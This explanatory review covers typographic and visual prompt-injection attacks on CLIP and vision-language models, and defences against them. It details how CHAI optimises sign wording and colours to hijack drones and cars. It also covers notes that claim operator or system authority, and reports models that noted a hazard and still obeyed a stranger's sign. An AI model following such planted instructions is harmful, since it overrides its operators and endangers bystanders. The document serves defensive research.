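In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for where in CLIP information about a written word appears. They wrote false labels on photographs, then trained simple linear classifiers to name either the object or the word from CLIP's internal summary of the picture at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the classifiers named the word correctly more than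 99% of the time. This held for every model size they tried.

### A thousand sticky notes

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) introduced the largest set of real photographs for testing this attack. Nine people with nine different phones took 1,162 pictures in homes, shops and streets. Each shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word or short phrase handwritten on it. The pictures include 660 different objects and 206 different words, some of them relevant to driving, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn".

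The team made two more versions of every photograph. In one, they covered the writing with the note's colour, leaving it blank. In the other, they put the word back digitally, in a standard typeface and the colour of the original ink. Comparing the versions isolates the effect of the word, because the object, the lighting and the note stay the same.

For a model like CLIP, the test asks whether the picture is more similar to the object's name or to the word on the note. For a VLM, it is a multiple-choice question with the same two answers in random order. Guessing would score 50%. The percentages show how often each model chose the object:

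| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP (large version) | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| CLIPA, a similar design trained on other data | 99.6% | 74.8% | 65.8% |
| SigLIP, Google's variant of CLIP (base version) | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion weights | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion weights | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion weights | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
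| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

The large version of OpenAI's CLIP lost 65 percentage points of accuracy and did worse than guessing, because it chose the written word about two times in three. Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 points with handwriting and 36 with digital text. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital words are a fair substitute for handwriting in research. That is roughly right for VLMs, but digital words are clearly the stronger attack on models like CLIP, perhaps because they are easier to read. Larger notes also reduced accuracy more than smaller ones.

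The two-answer format may overstate how large these losses would be in use, because the misleading word is always one of the options. A system that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories may not include "taxi" on its list, but an attacker who knows the list can choose a word from it.

The training data made a large difference. CLIPA lost 25 points and OpenAI's encoder lost 65, although the two differ mainly in their data and training procedure. Westerhoff and colleagues also compared ten copies of one smaller design, each trained on a different collection, and the copies' accuracy with handwritten words ranged from 68% to 92%. A copy trained on an unfiltered collection of web pictures scored 88.7%. Another scored only 71.2% after training on a subset of the same collection, which the collection's makers had selected by keeping the pictures and captions that OpenAI's CLIP rated as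 good matches. This is probably because a model that can read text gives high scores to pictures whose captions repeat the visible words, so the selected pictures train the next model to read text too.

The models trained on the smallest collections lost almost no accuracy when the word was added, probably because they never learned to read. Several did slightly better with the word than without it. These models as a group were also worse at recognising objects, and chose the wrong answer for between a tenth and a quarter of the pictures with blank notes.

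### What a language model adds

Every LLaVA model in the table uses the large version of OpenAI's CLIP as its image encoder. That encoder scored 33.9% on its own, but the largest LLaVA chose the object 84.9% of the time. The encoder's output must therefore still contain plenty of information about the object, which a capable language model can recover. CLIP classifies a picture from one summary vector, while LLaVA's language model receives a separate vector for each small patch, so the patches showing the clock can still indicate a clock.

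Switching to a sturdier encoder did not protect LLaVA from handwritten words. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA, with a language model of 7 billion weights, that used CLIPA as its encoder, and compared it with the usual version, which uses OpenAI's. The CLIPA version was weaker in general, scoring 89.7% with blank notes where the usual version scored 97.2%. With handwritten words, the scores fell to 45.5% and 54.7%. The word therefore caused nearly the same loss in both versions, 44 points with CLIPA and 42 with OpenAI's encoder.

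This was a small experiment, with one language model, two encoders and no tuning of the training settings for the new encoder. Still, it suggests that the score of an encoder on its own is a poor guide to how a VLM built on it will behave. An encoder can keep a word out of its summary vector and still pass it on through the patches. (Encoders that have undergone adversarial training are a separate case.)

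Adding the warning "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question also left the VLMs about as vulnerable as before.

Larger language models usually resisted the misleading words better, but not always. The 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored 71.0%, well below the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA.

By 2026 single handwritten words had become a weak test for the better VLMs. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, tried four VLMs from 2025 on the SCAM photographs and on two sets of more elaborate attacks. In SceneTAP, a program plans both the text and its position so that it suits the scene. In the other set, a VLM composes misleading text for each picture. The percentages show how often each model still answered correctly:

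| Model | Handwritten SCAM word | Text planned to suit the scene | Text composed by a VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 8 billion weights | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion weights | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion weights | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |

The attack accounts for most of these errors but not all of them, since two of the models averaged 89% on clean pictures in a sample drawn equally from the three sets. The results show that a model can ignore an unrelated word on a sticky note and still be misled by text chosen to be believable. They don't cover the stronger models released during 2026.

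### When going by the label is right

Arguably, these models should rely on labels. A white powder in a jar may be salt or sugar, and the label is the best evidence of which it is. Labels on products, shops and museum exhibits are nearly always true, so a model that uses them will be right more often than one that doesn't.

The objection holds for the jar but not for the apple. A label should change the answer less when the object's appearance already makes clear what it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a label multiplies the odds of the thing it names by 1,000. The powder looks as much like sugar as salt, so the label makes the odds 1,000 to 1 for salt. Judged by appearance alone, the apple is a million times more likely to be an apple than an iPod, and the label reduces those odds only to 1,000 to 1. A model that answers "iPod" has given the label far too much weight.

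Labels in training pictures are mostly true because most people who write labels want to inform. That reliability stops being relevant when an attacker writes the label, because the attacker deliberately puts it where it is false.

The objection is a better defence of CLIP than of a VLM. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and a caption for a clock beside a "taxi" sign might well mention a taxi. Westerhoff and colleagues asked the VLMs what entity the image depicts, and a note that says "taxi" doesn't depict a taxi.

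A model can read well and still resist misleading words. Among the LLaVA models, which share an encoder, the one with 34 billion weights scores four to six points higher than those with 7 billion on a standard test of reading text in pictures, and it is also much harder to fool with a sticky note. Better readers may be more vulnerable, however, when the text gives an instruction instead of a false name. Subaru Kimura and colleagues reported in 2024 that VLMs with better reading skills were easier to divert from their task this way.

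People face the same conflict but handle it differently. In 1935 the psychologist John Ridley Stroop asked people to name the ink colour of words that spelled other colours, such as "red" printed in blue. This took them 74% longer than naming the colours of plain squares. In later experiments with misleading words printed over drawings of objects, people named the drawings more slowly but seldom said the word instead. People cannot stop themselves from reading the word, and it slows them down, but they still distinguish it from the object. Most people would describe Goh's apple as an apple with "iPod" written on it. CLIP has to put both facts into one vector and then choose a single label.

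### Taking the word out of CLIP

Most defences try to weaken the word's effect on CLIP, and they do so at different points between the picture and the answer.

Joanna Materzyńska, Antonio Torralba and David Bau modified CLIP's output vectors in *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP* (2022). They learned a projection, a fixed matrix that multiplies every picture's vector and is meant to keep information about appearance while discarding information about spelling. This can work only if a written "taxi" and a visible taxi change the vector in partly different ways. In the simplified example above, both changed the vector in exactly the same direction, so no matrix could separate them.

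PAINT, by Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues (2022), changes the weights. The team trained a copy of the model further on pictures with misleading text, then blended the copy with the original:

new weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × retrained weights

If a weight is 0.20 in the original and 0.30 in the retrained copy, blending them with an α of 0.5 gives 0.25. Retraining alone tends to damage a model's other abilities, and the blend keeps more of those abilities and part of the new resistance.

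Hiroki Azuma and Yusuke Matsui (2023) changed the text phrases and left the image processing as it was. Their Defense-Prefix is an artificial word, learned from examples, that goes before each class name, so that "a photo of a clock" becomes "a photo of a [prefix] clock". The prefix shifts the phrase's vector so that it matches an actual clock in the image better than the written word "clock". In tests by Hufe and colleagues, it raised one CLIP model's accuracy from 51% to 83% on Materzyńska's set of photographs, but only from 54% to 62% on a larger set. The method has no obvious use in a VLM that answers open questions, because there are no class names to prefix.

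Later defences target the parts of the network that process writing. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained a second network to re-express CLIP's internal activity as thousands of features, only some of which are active at a time. They then suppressed the features that responded to pictures with writing on them, and reported better protection than earlier methods.

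Dyslexify removes attention heads from CLIP's image encoder. The usual version of this encoder cuts the picture into a grid of patches and keeps a vector for each, plus an extra vector, called the class token, that summarizes the picture. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information between these vectors. A head gives every patch a weight that determines how much the patch contributes to the summary.

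To find the heads that carry text, Hufe and colleagues added words to the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs. They scored each head by the share of its attention that went there:

T = sum over pictures of [ attention to text patches / attention to all patches ]

In a grid of 14 rows, a head that attended evenly would give those two rows about 14% of its attention. Most heads showed no preference for them, but a few in the second half of the network gave them far more. The most text-sensitive head in the smallest model also responded strongly to some of the supposedly clean photographs, which contained watermarks or copyright notices.

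A high score doesn't prove that a head causes the errors, so the team removed heads one at a time, starting with the highest score, and put a head back if removing it didn't improve accuracy on attacked pictures. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one percentage point, or after ten removals in a row that didn't help. This took out 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and no more than about a tenth of the heads in any model. On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes with false labels written on them, accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points, depending on the model, with the largest gain from 46.70% to 68.76%. No model lost as much as 1% on the unaltered photographs.

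The same change makes the models worse at reading. The altered models scored 8 to 30 points lower at matching pictures of words with the right spelling, and the smallest fell from 56% to 25%. Whether that matters depends on the task. Hufe and colleagues applied the method to a version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. Writing on the pictures reduced its accuracy on one set from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the heads brought it back up to 81.4%. This task doesn't require reading, and removing the heads slightly improved accuracy on three of four sets of unaltered pictures. In X-rays, however, a printed "R" often marks the patient's right side, and a model that couldn't read it might lose useful information. A model that helps a blind person tell two medicine bottles apart must be able to read the labels.

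Hufe and colleagues also tried a much cruder method, running ordinary text-detection software on each picture and blurring any text it found. On the main test, this did better than removing heads in all five models, by between 2 and 11 points, and it changed accuracy on clean pictures by at most 0.3 points. But the software has to process every picture, while heads only need to be removed once.

None of these tests included an attacker who knew about the defence. The team argues that such a test isn't feasible because nobody can compute gradients for a choice of words. But an attacker doesn't need gradients to try different words, sizes and positions on a released model until an attack works.

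### Finding the reading heads without labels

Dyslexify's trial removals need a large set of labelled pictures. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) avoid them by asking what a head copies as well as where it attends. They draw many random directions in the space of a head's output and calculate how much each patch pushes the output in a given direction:

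contribution of a patch = A × (V − F)

A is the head's attention to the patch, V is how strongly the patch's content points in the chosen direction, and F is the average of V over all patches, weighted by attention. Suppose a head gives 0.4 of its attention to a patch of text with a V of 5, and 0.6 to a patch of background with a V of 0.5. F is then 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 2.3. The text contributes 0.4 × (5 − 2.3) = 1.08 and the background contributes 0.6 × (0.5 − 2.3) = −1.08, so in this direction the head is passing on text. A head counts as a reading head if its score for text, averaged over many directions and pictures, is unusually high.

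The search uses 1,280 pictures and takes less than a minute. Averaged over five CLIP models, it raised accuracy on the largest set of handwritten attacks to 71.7%, compared with 67.0% for Dyslexify with the same small supply of pictures. The published version of Dyslexify uses far more pictures and reached 68.5%. The improvement over Dyslexify is therefore smaller when each method has the data it was designed for.

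The companion paper on label-free localization tries to reduce the accuracy lost on ordinary pictures. Liu and colleagues report that suppressing the reading heads on every picture improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% but reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by up to 1%. Their second version measures how strongly each reading head responds to pictures without text, then suppresses a head only when its response is well above that normal range. This should leave the network almost unaltered when it processes a clean photograph, and they report that it keeps the protection with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

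The same approach barely helps VLMs. Liu and colleagues switched off the reading heads in the encoders of seven VLMs from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families. On questions about pictures with misleading text, accuracy rose by 0.01 to 1.73 percentage points, from baselines of 44% to 70%. Liu and colleagues call these gains substantial, but they are far smaller than the gains for CLIP. Hufe and colleagues had expected such a problem, because Dyslexify keeps text out of only the summary vector, and VLMs such as LLaVA also use the patches. But Liu's team removed the heads' output from the patches too, so either the text reaches the language model by other routes or the remaining errors have other causes.

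### Changing the word and asking again

QuISE edits the picture, not the model, so it also works on commercial VLMs whose internals are secret. Lu and colleagues first tested which edits help, and found that the attack depends on what the misleading text means and very little on how it looks. On 600 attacked pictures, two VLMs averaged 57.1% correct. Blurring, rotating, shrinking or fading the text, or changing its font, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Deleting the text or changing its meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on clean pictures.

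In this defence, the VLM first picks out any text that might affect its answer to the user's question. Software then makes two copies of the picture, replacing that text in each copy with a different word unrelated to both the question and the picture. The VLM answers the question for both copies. If the two answers agree, the system uses that answer. If they differ, it keeps the VLM's answer for the original picture.

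For the clock beside the "taxi" note, both copies should produce the answer "clock". If the user had asked what the note says, the copies would produce different answers, and the system would fall back on the original. The system therefore usually keeps a correct reading without having to determine whether the text is an attack.

Across the four VLMs, QuISE corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors caused by the attacks and made 0.5% to 1.1% of the correct answers wrong. A rival method, which prompts the VLM to inspect any suspicious text before answering, corrected 19% to 29% of the errors and made up to 13% of the correct answers wrong. On clean pictures of aircraft, food and everyday objects, where the questions didn't involve reading, QuISE made no correct answers wrong.

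The system does worse on questions that require reading, where Qwen2.5-VL kept only about 80% of its usual score. With a single edited copy and no check for agreement, it kept 40%, so adding the second copy and the check prevents much of the damage. The check could still fail in a case like the jar of white powder. If each copy replaced "salt" with an unrelated word, the VLM might guess "sugar" from the appearance both times, and the system would then discard the true label because the two guesses matched.

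## Printed signs that a robot treats as orders

Some experimental robots, drones and cars use a vision-language model (VLM) to decide what to do. The model receives camera pictures and a written task, and outputs a command such as "brake", which ordinary control software carries out. A traffic-sign classifier cannot interpret a homemade sign telling drivers to go ahead, but a VLM can read the sign and act on it.

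Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker puts an instruction into material that the model reads while working for someone else. In *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that would take over a machine in this way. Embodied AI is AI that controls something physical.

### Three machines that read

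Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who can place a sign or a screen in the camera's view but cannot touch the machine or its software. The attacker can query the model without seeing its internals and knows the machine's task and written instructions.

In one task, a drone must make an emergency landing on either an empty roof or a crowded one. The attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof to mark it as safe. Another task uses DriveLM, a research driving system that asks a VLM a series of questions about six camera views and then outputs an action. Here the attacker wants the car to drive on while people are crossing in front of it. The last task uses CloudTrack, which helps a drone search for a particular vehicle. The target is a police patrol car, and the attacker puts lettering on an ordinary car so that the drone follows that one instead.

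The text on the driving sign is an order, the text on the roof sign is a false claim, and the lettering on the car is a false label, much like the "taxi" note beside the clock. So only the driving task directly tests whether a model follows a stranger's instruction.

### Choosing the words, then the colours

The search looks for the sign π that maximises:

number of pictures i for which f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ

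Iᵢ is a picture of the scene, g draws the sign into it, p is the machine's written task, f is the model and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The same sign has to work in many pictures because the attacker can't know exactly where the camera will be.

In the first stage, another language model proposes a short phrase. Software draws it into the pictures in plain, high-contrast colours and counts how often the target model gives the intended answer. The language model receives that score before proposing the next phrase, and this repeats until there are ten phrases.

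The second stage chooses a phrase from this list and colours for the letters and background. There are about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ combinations, and the attacker has no gradient to guide the search. The program starts with all options equally likely, tests a sample of signs and keeps the best. In the next round, it makes the options used in those signs more likely. For example, if six of the ten best signs share a phrase, the next round might use that phrase about 60% of the time. The method could also vary font, size and position, but the team varied only wording and colour to limit the number of queries.

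The team tested GPT-4o and the 8-billion-weight version of InternVL2.5, and compared their signs with those of SceneTAP, which plans text for each picture separately. The percentages show how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The last column uses pictures that played no part in the search:

| Task and model | No sign | SceneTAP | CHAI | CHAI, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
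| Landing, GPT-4o | 0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Landing, InternVL | 15.5% | 26.5% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| DriveLM, GPT-4o | 6.2% | 55.7% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM, InternVL | 29.4% | 47.7% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| CloudTrack, GPT-4o | 0% | 77.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| CloudTrack, InternVL | 14.5% | 42.5% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

An earlier version of the study put the GPT-4o landing figure at 68.1%, which also appears in UC Santa Cruz's 2026 announcement, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*.

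The results for GPT-4o are strong, including on new pictures. InternVL's driving results are much weaker than they look, because it often gave the dangerous answer without a sign. On new pictures, the sign raised the rate of dangerous answers by only 18 percentage points, and the rates with and without the sign each have a reported uncertainty of about 15 points.

Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, where the drone's view changed as it moved. This time, debris covered the unsafe roof. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but went to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs with the sign.

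For a physical test, they printed signs on paper and photographed them with the camera of a miniature robotic car in a university corridor. GPT-4o gave the attacker's command for 87.8% of photographs when the sign was on another small vehicle and 92.5% when it stood nearby, compared with 4.3% without a sign. InternVL's figures were 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4%. The percentages count wrong commands and don't show how often the car would have crashed. The photographs without a sign also lacked the object that had carried it, so the test doesn't show how the models would have responded to the same object with a blank sign.

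### Seeing the danger and following the sign

In the corridor, GPT-4o correctly described the other vehicle and warned that moving forward could cause a collision. It then told the car to go ahead because the sign suggested this was safe. In a street scene, DriveLM still identified the pedestrians and other vehicles but chose to turn across the crossing, and its stated reason was that it was following the traffic signals. In the simulator, the model identified the other roof as apparently empty but rejected it because nothing there indicated it was safe.

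Here the model describes the scene well enough to make the right decision, but then gives a stranger's text more weight than the danger it has just described. It fails to judge who is entitled to instruct it, which is a different error from misidentifying an object, as when a model calls an apple an iPod.

A VLM's design makes that judgement difficult because its language model processes the picture and the written task together, and a word on a sign doesn't show who put it there. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call the result "trust boundary confusion". They point out that an instruction to turn right may direct a car around a roadblock, apply only to people looking for parking, or send the car off a cliff.

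A driver who sees a homemade sign telling traffic to go through a busy crossing ignores it and brakes. Even an official sign wouldn't make it acceptable to hit someone. But most drivers would stop for a handwritten warning that a bridge has collapsed, because few people would have a reason to invent it and stopping for a false warning wastes only a little time. People therefore judge a sign by who probably made it and how much harm a mistake would do, as well as by whether it looks official.

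### Notes that claim authority

If the problem is authority, a note that claims authority should work better than one that doesn't. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested this with 20 notes written without optimisation. They photographed a robot arm's table, which held plastic fruit and vegetables and three coloured baskets, with one printed note in each scene. Three VLMs then had to plan how to put a fruit in the correct basket, but the arm never moved.

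The percentages show how often the plan matched what the note's author wanted, averaged over three versions of the operator's command:

| Kind of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| States a new sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Contradicts the operator | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
| Claims to come from the system, an operator or a safety procedure | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
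| All attack notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

A friendly note with no instruction never produced the result an attacker would want. The notes differed in their requests as well as their claimed authority, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of authority, but the gap is large for two of the models. Notes with a new sorting rule worked only when the operator's command had stated a rule for the note to replace.

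In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. The models had to choose a basket before explaining their choice, so the explanations are good evidence that they had read the note but weaker evidence of why they obeyed it. Qwen may have resisted because it overlooked the note rather than because it had better judgement. Its explanation didn't mention the note in about four-fifths of the attacks that failed on it, and Samarakoon and colleagues suspect that more conspicuous notes would work better.

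### Why would the colours matter?

Some of CHAI's results are hard to explain by authority, because they depended on a sign's colours. In one street scene, a one-word sign worked in one set of colours but not in another. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with well-chosen words worked 25.5% of the time in plain colours and 72.8% of the time when the program also chose the colours. Alvaro Cardenas, who co-led the work, told UC Santa Cruz that the team does not yet understand why.

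Part of the effect is therefore probably perceptual. Some colours may make the words easier for the model to read, or make the sign stand out more from the rest of the picture. They might also make the sign look more official, which would again make authority the explanation. Asking the model to read out each sign before it decides would help separate these possibilities. Being able to read a sign is evidently not enough to make a model follow it. Chang and colleagues found that most of the seven models they tested could read out more than 80% of the instructions overlaid on pictures, yet the same text had little effect on the plans that several of them made.

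Burbano and colleagues also tested a conventional adversarial patch on the landing task, using full access to a version of LLaVA to compute it. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time. These rates aren't directly comparable with those for the signs, because the model was different. In one example, the patch filled LLaVA's explanation with stray symbols, whereas the signs left GPT-4o's explanations fluent.

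The study used just over a hundred pictures and two models from 2024. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports that earlier attacks using text in pictures are far weaker against leading commercial models. Its own attack, which rewords the text until a version works, still succeeded against those models. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-5 followed almost no misleading text in their tests, but it also followed only 3.7% of the helpful text.

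### Separating instructions from observations

Burbano and colleagues propose filtering text out of the picture or the model's output, training models to resist such signs, and adapting existing provable defences against patches, but they did not test any of these. In slides for a 2026 conference talk, they explain that the main difficulty is telling which signs are legitimate, since these machines have to read real stop signs. Authentication could work in a home, where a device might accept orders only from the household, but a car on a public street has to respond to road workers it has never seen. The researchers conclude that the machine must judge whether an instruction suits its situation and mission.

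Samarakoon and colleagues tested three simple defences against their notes. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the scene reduced the attacks' success rate to 6.7% for GPT-4o, 0.3% for Gemini and zero for Qwen. Asking the same model in a separate call whether the plan followed the operator's command reduced the rate to 4.1%, 2.9% and zero, respectively. Covering all text in the picture stopped every attack, but it would also stop a robot from reading a medicine label.

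The warning worked for the robot, but a similar warning did almost nothing for VLMs naming objects beside sticky notes. This may be because a warning can tell a model whose orders to follow but doesn't help it identify an object. The two studies used different models and warnings, however, so this explanation is tentative. Samarakoon and colleagues did not try their defences on optimised signs like CHAI's.

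Chang and colleagues tested a filter that removed embedded instructions on a GPT-4o system for editing pictures. It blocked all the misleading instructions, but also all the helpful ones, such as copyright warnings. Their alternative calls the model three times. The first call lists any text and symbols in the picture. The second compares them with the user's request and a set of safety rules, and classifies them as helpful or misleading. The third makes the plan, following helpful text and ignoring misleading text. With this method, misleading text succeeded in 2.46% of cases on average across the models, and most models followed more than 95% of the helpful text.

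The separate judgement was essential. When Chang and colleagues used only the call that lists the text, six of the seven models followed misleading instructions more often than they did with no defence, and Gemini's rate rose from 5.5% to 36%. Copying an instruction out of the picture probably makes it look more like an ordinary part of the prompt.

They also recreated CHAI's landing attack. An unprotected Qwen model chose the crowded roof and the three-call version chose a safe one, but they showed only this one example and gave no success rate. Three calls may be too slow for a moving car. The design also depends heavily on the second call, because if that call classifies a sign as helpful, the planner follows the sign instead of the user's request.

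Training can also teach a model whose instructions come first. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) trains VLMs to follow the system's instructions over the user's, which are shown as pictures of text. This protected better than text-only training against several attacks that hide requests in images, though a stranger's sign on a street is a different case from a user's instructions.

None of these tests shows how well a robot's defences would work against someone who redesigns the sign to defeat them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers who adapted to the defences of software agents that browse the web succeeded more than 90% of the time on average.

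## Pictures with two readings: decoy fonts, hybrid images, and shape against texture

Some pictures contain two messages in the same place, and people and models tend to report different ones. The Decoy Font, which the type company Mixfont released in July 2026, draws one text in thin, sharp outlines and another in soft grey shading behind them. In one of Mixfont's examples, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN".

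*Decoy Font protects messages from being read by AI* (Dezeen, 2026) describes how Eric Lu, founder of the company that made the font, showed GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 a picture with "sleep early" in its shading and "binge shows" in its outlines. Both models answered "binge shows". Lu's screenshots are weak evidence because they come from the font's maker, but *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested the font on 300 pictures, a set called DecoyBench. The two texts in each picture have the same number of words and letters, about four words each.

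Ten people typed every text they could read, with no limit on time or on their distance from the screen. Each picture had two readers. Six VLMs did the same task with two different prompts. One simply asked for all the text in the picture. The other explained the trick and told the model to read the outlines, then ignore them and look for the shading as if the picture were blurred. The percentages show how often each reader got a text exactly right, using the second prompt for the models:

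| Reader | Outlined text, 512 pixels | Shaded text, 512 pixels | Shaded text, 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7% | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.7% | 1.0% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99.3% | 0.3% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.0% | 0.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 94.0% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.0% | 0% | 98.3% |

With the simpler prompt, no model read any of the shaded texts correctly at 512 pixels. At 64 pixels, the models read 93.7% to 100% of them, depending on the model and prompt. Neither the models nor the people could read any of the outlined texts at that size.

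The explanation did make the Gemini models report a second text in most pictures, despite instructions not to guess. In a few of these answers, the model got some letters right and filled in the rest with plausible ones, but most answers were unrelated to the shading. The highest average similarity to the true text was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that similarity is due to chance, since "SORRY ROBOT" and "HAPPY HUMAN" score 0.18 despite sharing only a Y and a space.

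The gap between people and models is so large that ten readers are enough to establish it for this font. The exact human score is less certain, partly because the same people saw both sizes. Anyone who had already read the small version would have found the shaded text easier to spot in the large one. İncidelen and colleagues tested only one style of lettering, in English, at two sizes. They used each company's smaller models, without image tools, so a flagship model with tools to shrink the picture might do much better.

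### Why a smaller picture is easier to read

The two texts differ in spatial frequency, which describes how quickly a picture changes between light and dark. The outlines have a high frequency because they change within a few pixels, while the shading has a low frequency because it changes gradually across the width of a letter.

Shrinking a picture from 512 to 64 pixels replaces each block of 8 by 8 pixels with roughly its average. Suppose a black line one pixel wide (value 0) runs down a white background (value 255). Each block it crosses averages (7 × 255 + 0) ÷ 8, or about 223, so the line keeps an eighth of its contrast. A shaded stroke 40 pixels wide with a value of 120 becomes 5 pixels wide and keeps that value across most of its width. The small picture therefore keeps the shaded text but hardly any trace of the outlines.

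The font is a form of hybrid image, which combines the coarse part of one picture, A, with the fine part of another, B:

hybrid = blur(A) + [B − blur(B)]

A hybrid image combines a blurred copy of one picture with the fine detail of another. The fine detail is what remains after subtracting a blurred copy of the second picture from the original. In 2006 Aude Oliva, Antonio Torralba and Philippe Schyns showed that what people see in such an image depends on how far away they are. A famous example looks like Albert Einstein from close up and Marilyn Monroe from a distance.

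Distance matters because the eye responds to the angle that a detail covers. From 50 centimetres away, about 9 lines spaced 1 millimetre apart fit in each degree of the visual field. From 5 metres, about 87 fit, too many for the eye to separate, so the lines merge into an even grey and the large shapes remain visible. Squinting has a similar effect. In *Decoy Font*, posted by ray__ on the forum Hacker News, one reader reports seeing "SORRY ROBOT" first with reading glasses on and "HAPPY HUMAN" first without them. Another held the phone at an in-between distance and read "SAPPY ROMAN".

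Several people in that discussion saw the outlined text first, so the font doesn't separate people from machines as neatly as its maker suggests. The outlined words are in the picture, so reading them is correct. The models' mistake in DecoyBench is leaving out the other text when asked for all of it. People can correct this by looking at the picture differently, whereas a model without image tools has to work from one fixed grid of pixels.

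### What happens to the faint text inside the model

The results at 64 pixels show that the models can recognise the shaded letters, and the results at 512 pixels suggest that they fail to do so when the picture also contains something sharper. But the small picture contains no outlines, so it doesn't show what happens inside a model when both layers are present.

In a related kind of picture, an image generator arranges a scene so that its large light and dark areas form letters, which a person can see by squinting. *SMSP* (2026) measured the frequencies in such pictures and found that the scenery adds a lot of fine detail, while the hidden characters are mostly in the lower frequencies. *SemVink* (2025) found that VLMs could detect the hidden content once the pictures were shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels. It offers a different explanation, that a large picture gives the model about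 a thousand nearly identical patch vectors, which draw its attention to the background.

To separate the two explanations, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, changed the amount of fine detail while keeping the number of patch vectors constant. They scored transcriptions from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched the hidden text. The open model Qwen3.5-9B scored 26.4 on the original pictures, which typically produced 400 vectors, and 39.3 on blurred versions. With 64 vectors, it scored 29.2 without blurring and 67.0 with it. Changing the contrast helped much less. Fine detail is therefore a major cause. The number of vectors may also contribute, but reducing it removes some detail too, so the experiment can't fully isolate its effect.

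Peng and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the output of the model's vision encoder, as Hufe and colleagues had done to find written words in CLIP. With full-size pictures, these classifiers could tell almost perfectly whether a picture contained hidden text, but they were much worse at identifying the character. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their best identification scores were 0.72 for ten Chinese characters and 0.61 for ten Latin letters. Using only the patches that lay on a Chinese character's strokes raised the Chinese score to 0.77.

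Training can strengthen the weak signal. Peng and colleagues gave one copy of the model the original picture, a small version and the correct transcription, then trained a second copy, given only the original, to match the first copy's word probabilities. The second copy scored 88.6. Training only the encoder brought the score to 71.1, while training only the language model brought it to 29.3, hardly better than no training. The encoder was therefore the main obstacle, which may be why explaining the trick in words helped the models so little on DecoyBench. The training also made the model somewhat worse at ordinary reading tasks.

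The same study tested larger models on 1,076 pictures from a real content-moderation system. Six people scored 98.6 on them:

| Model | Original picture | Shrunk to an eighth | Shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before the training | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |

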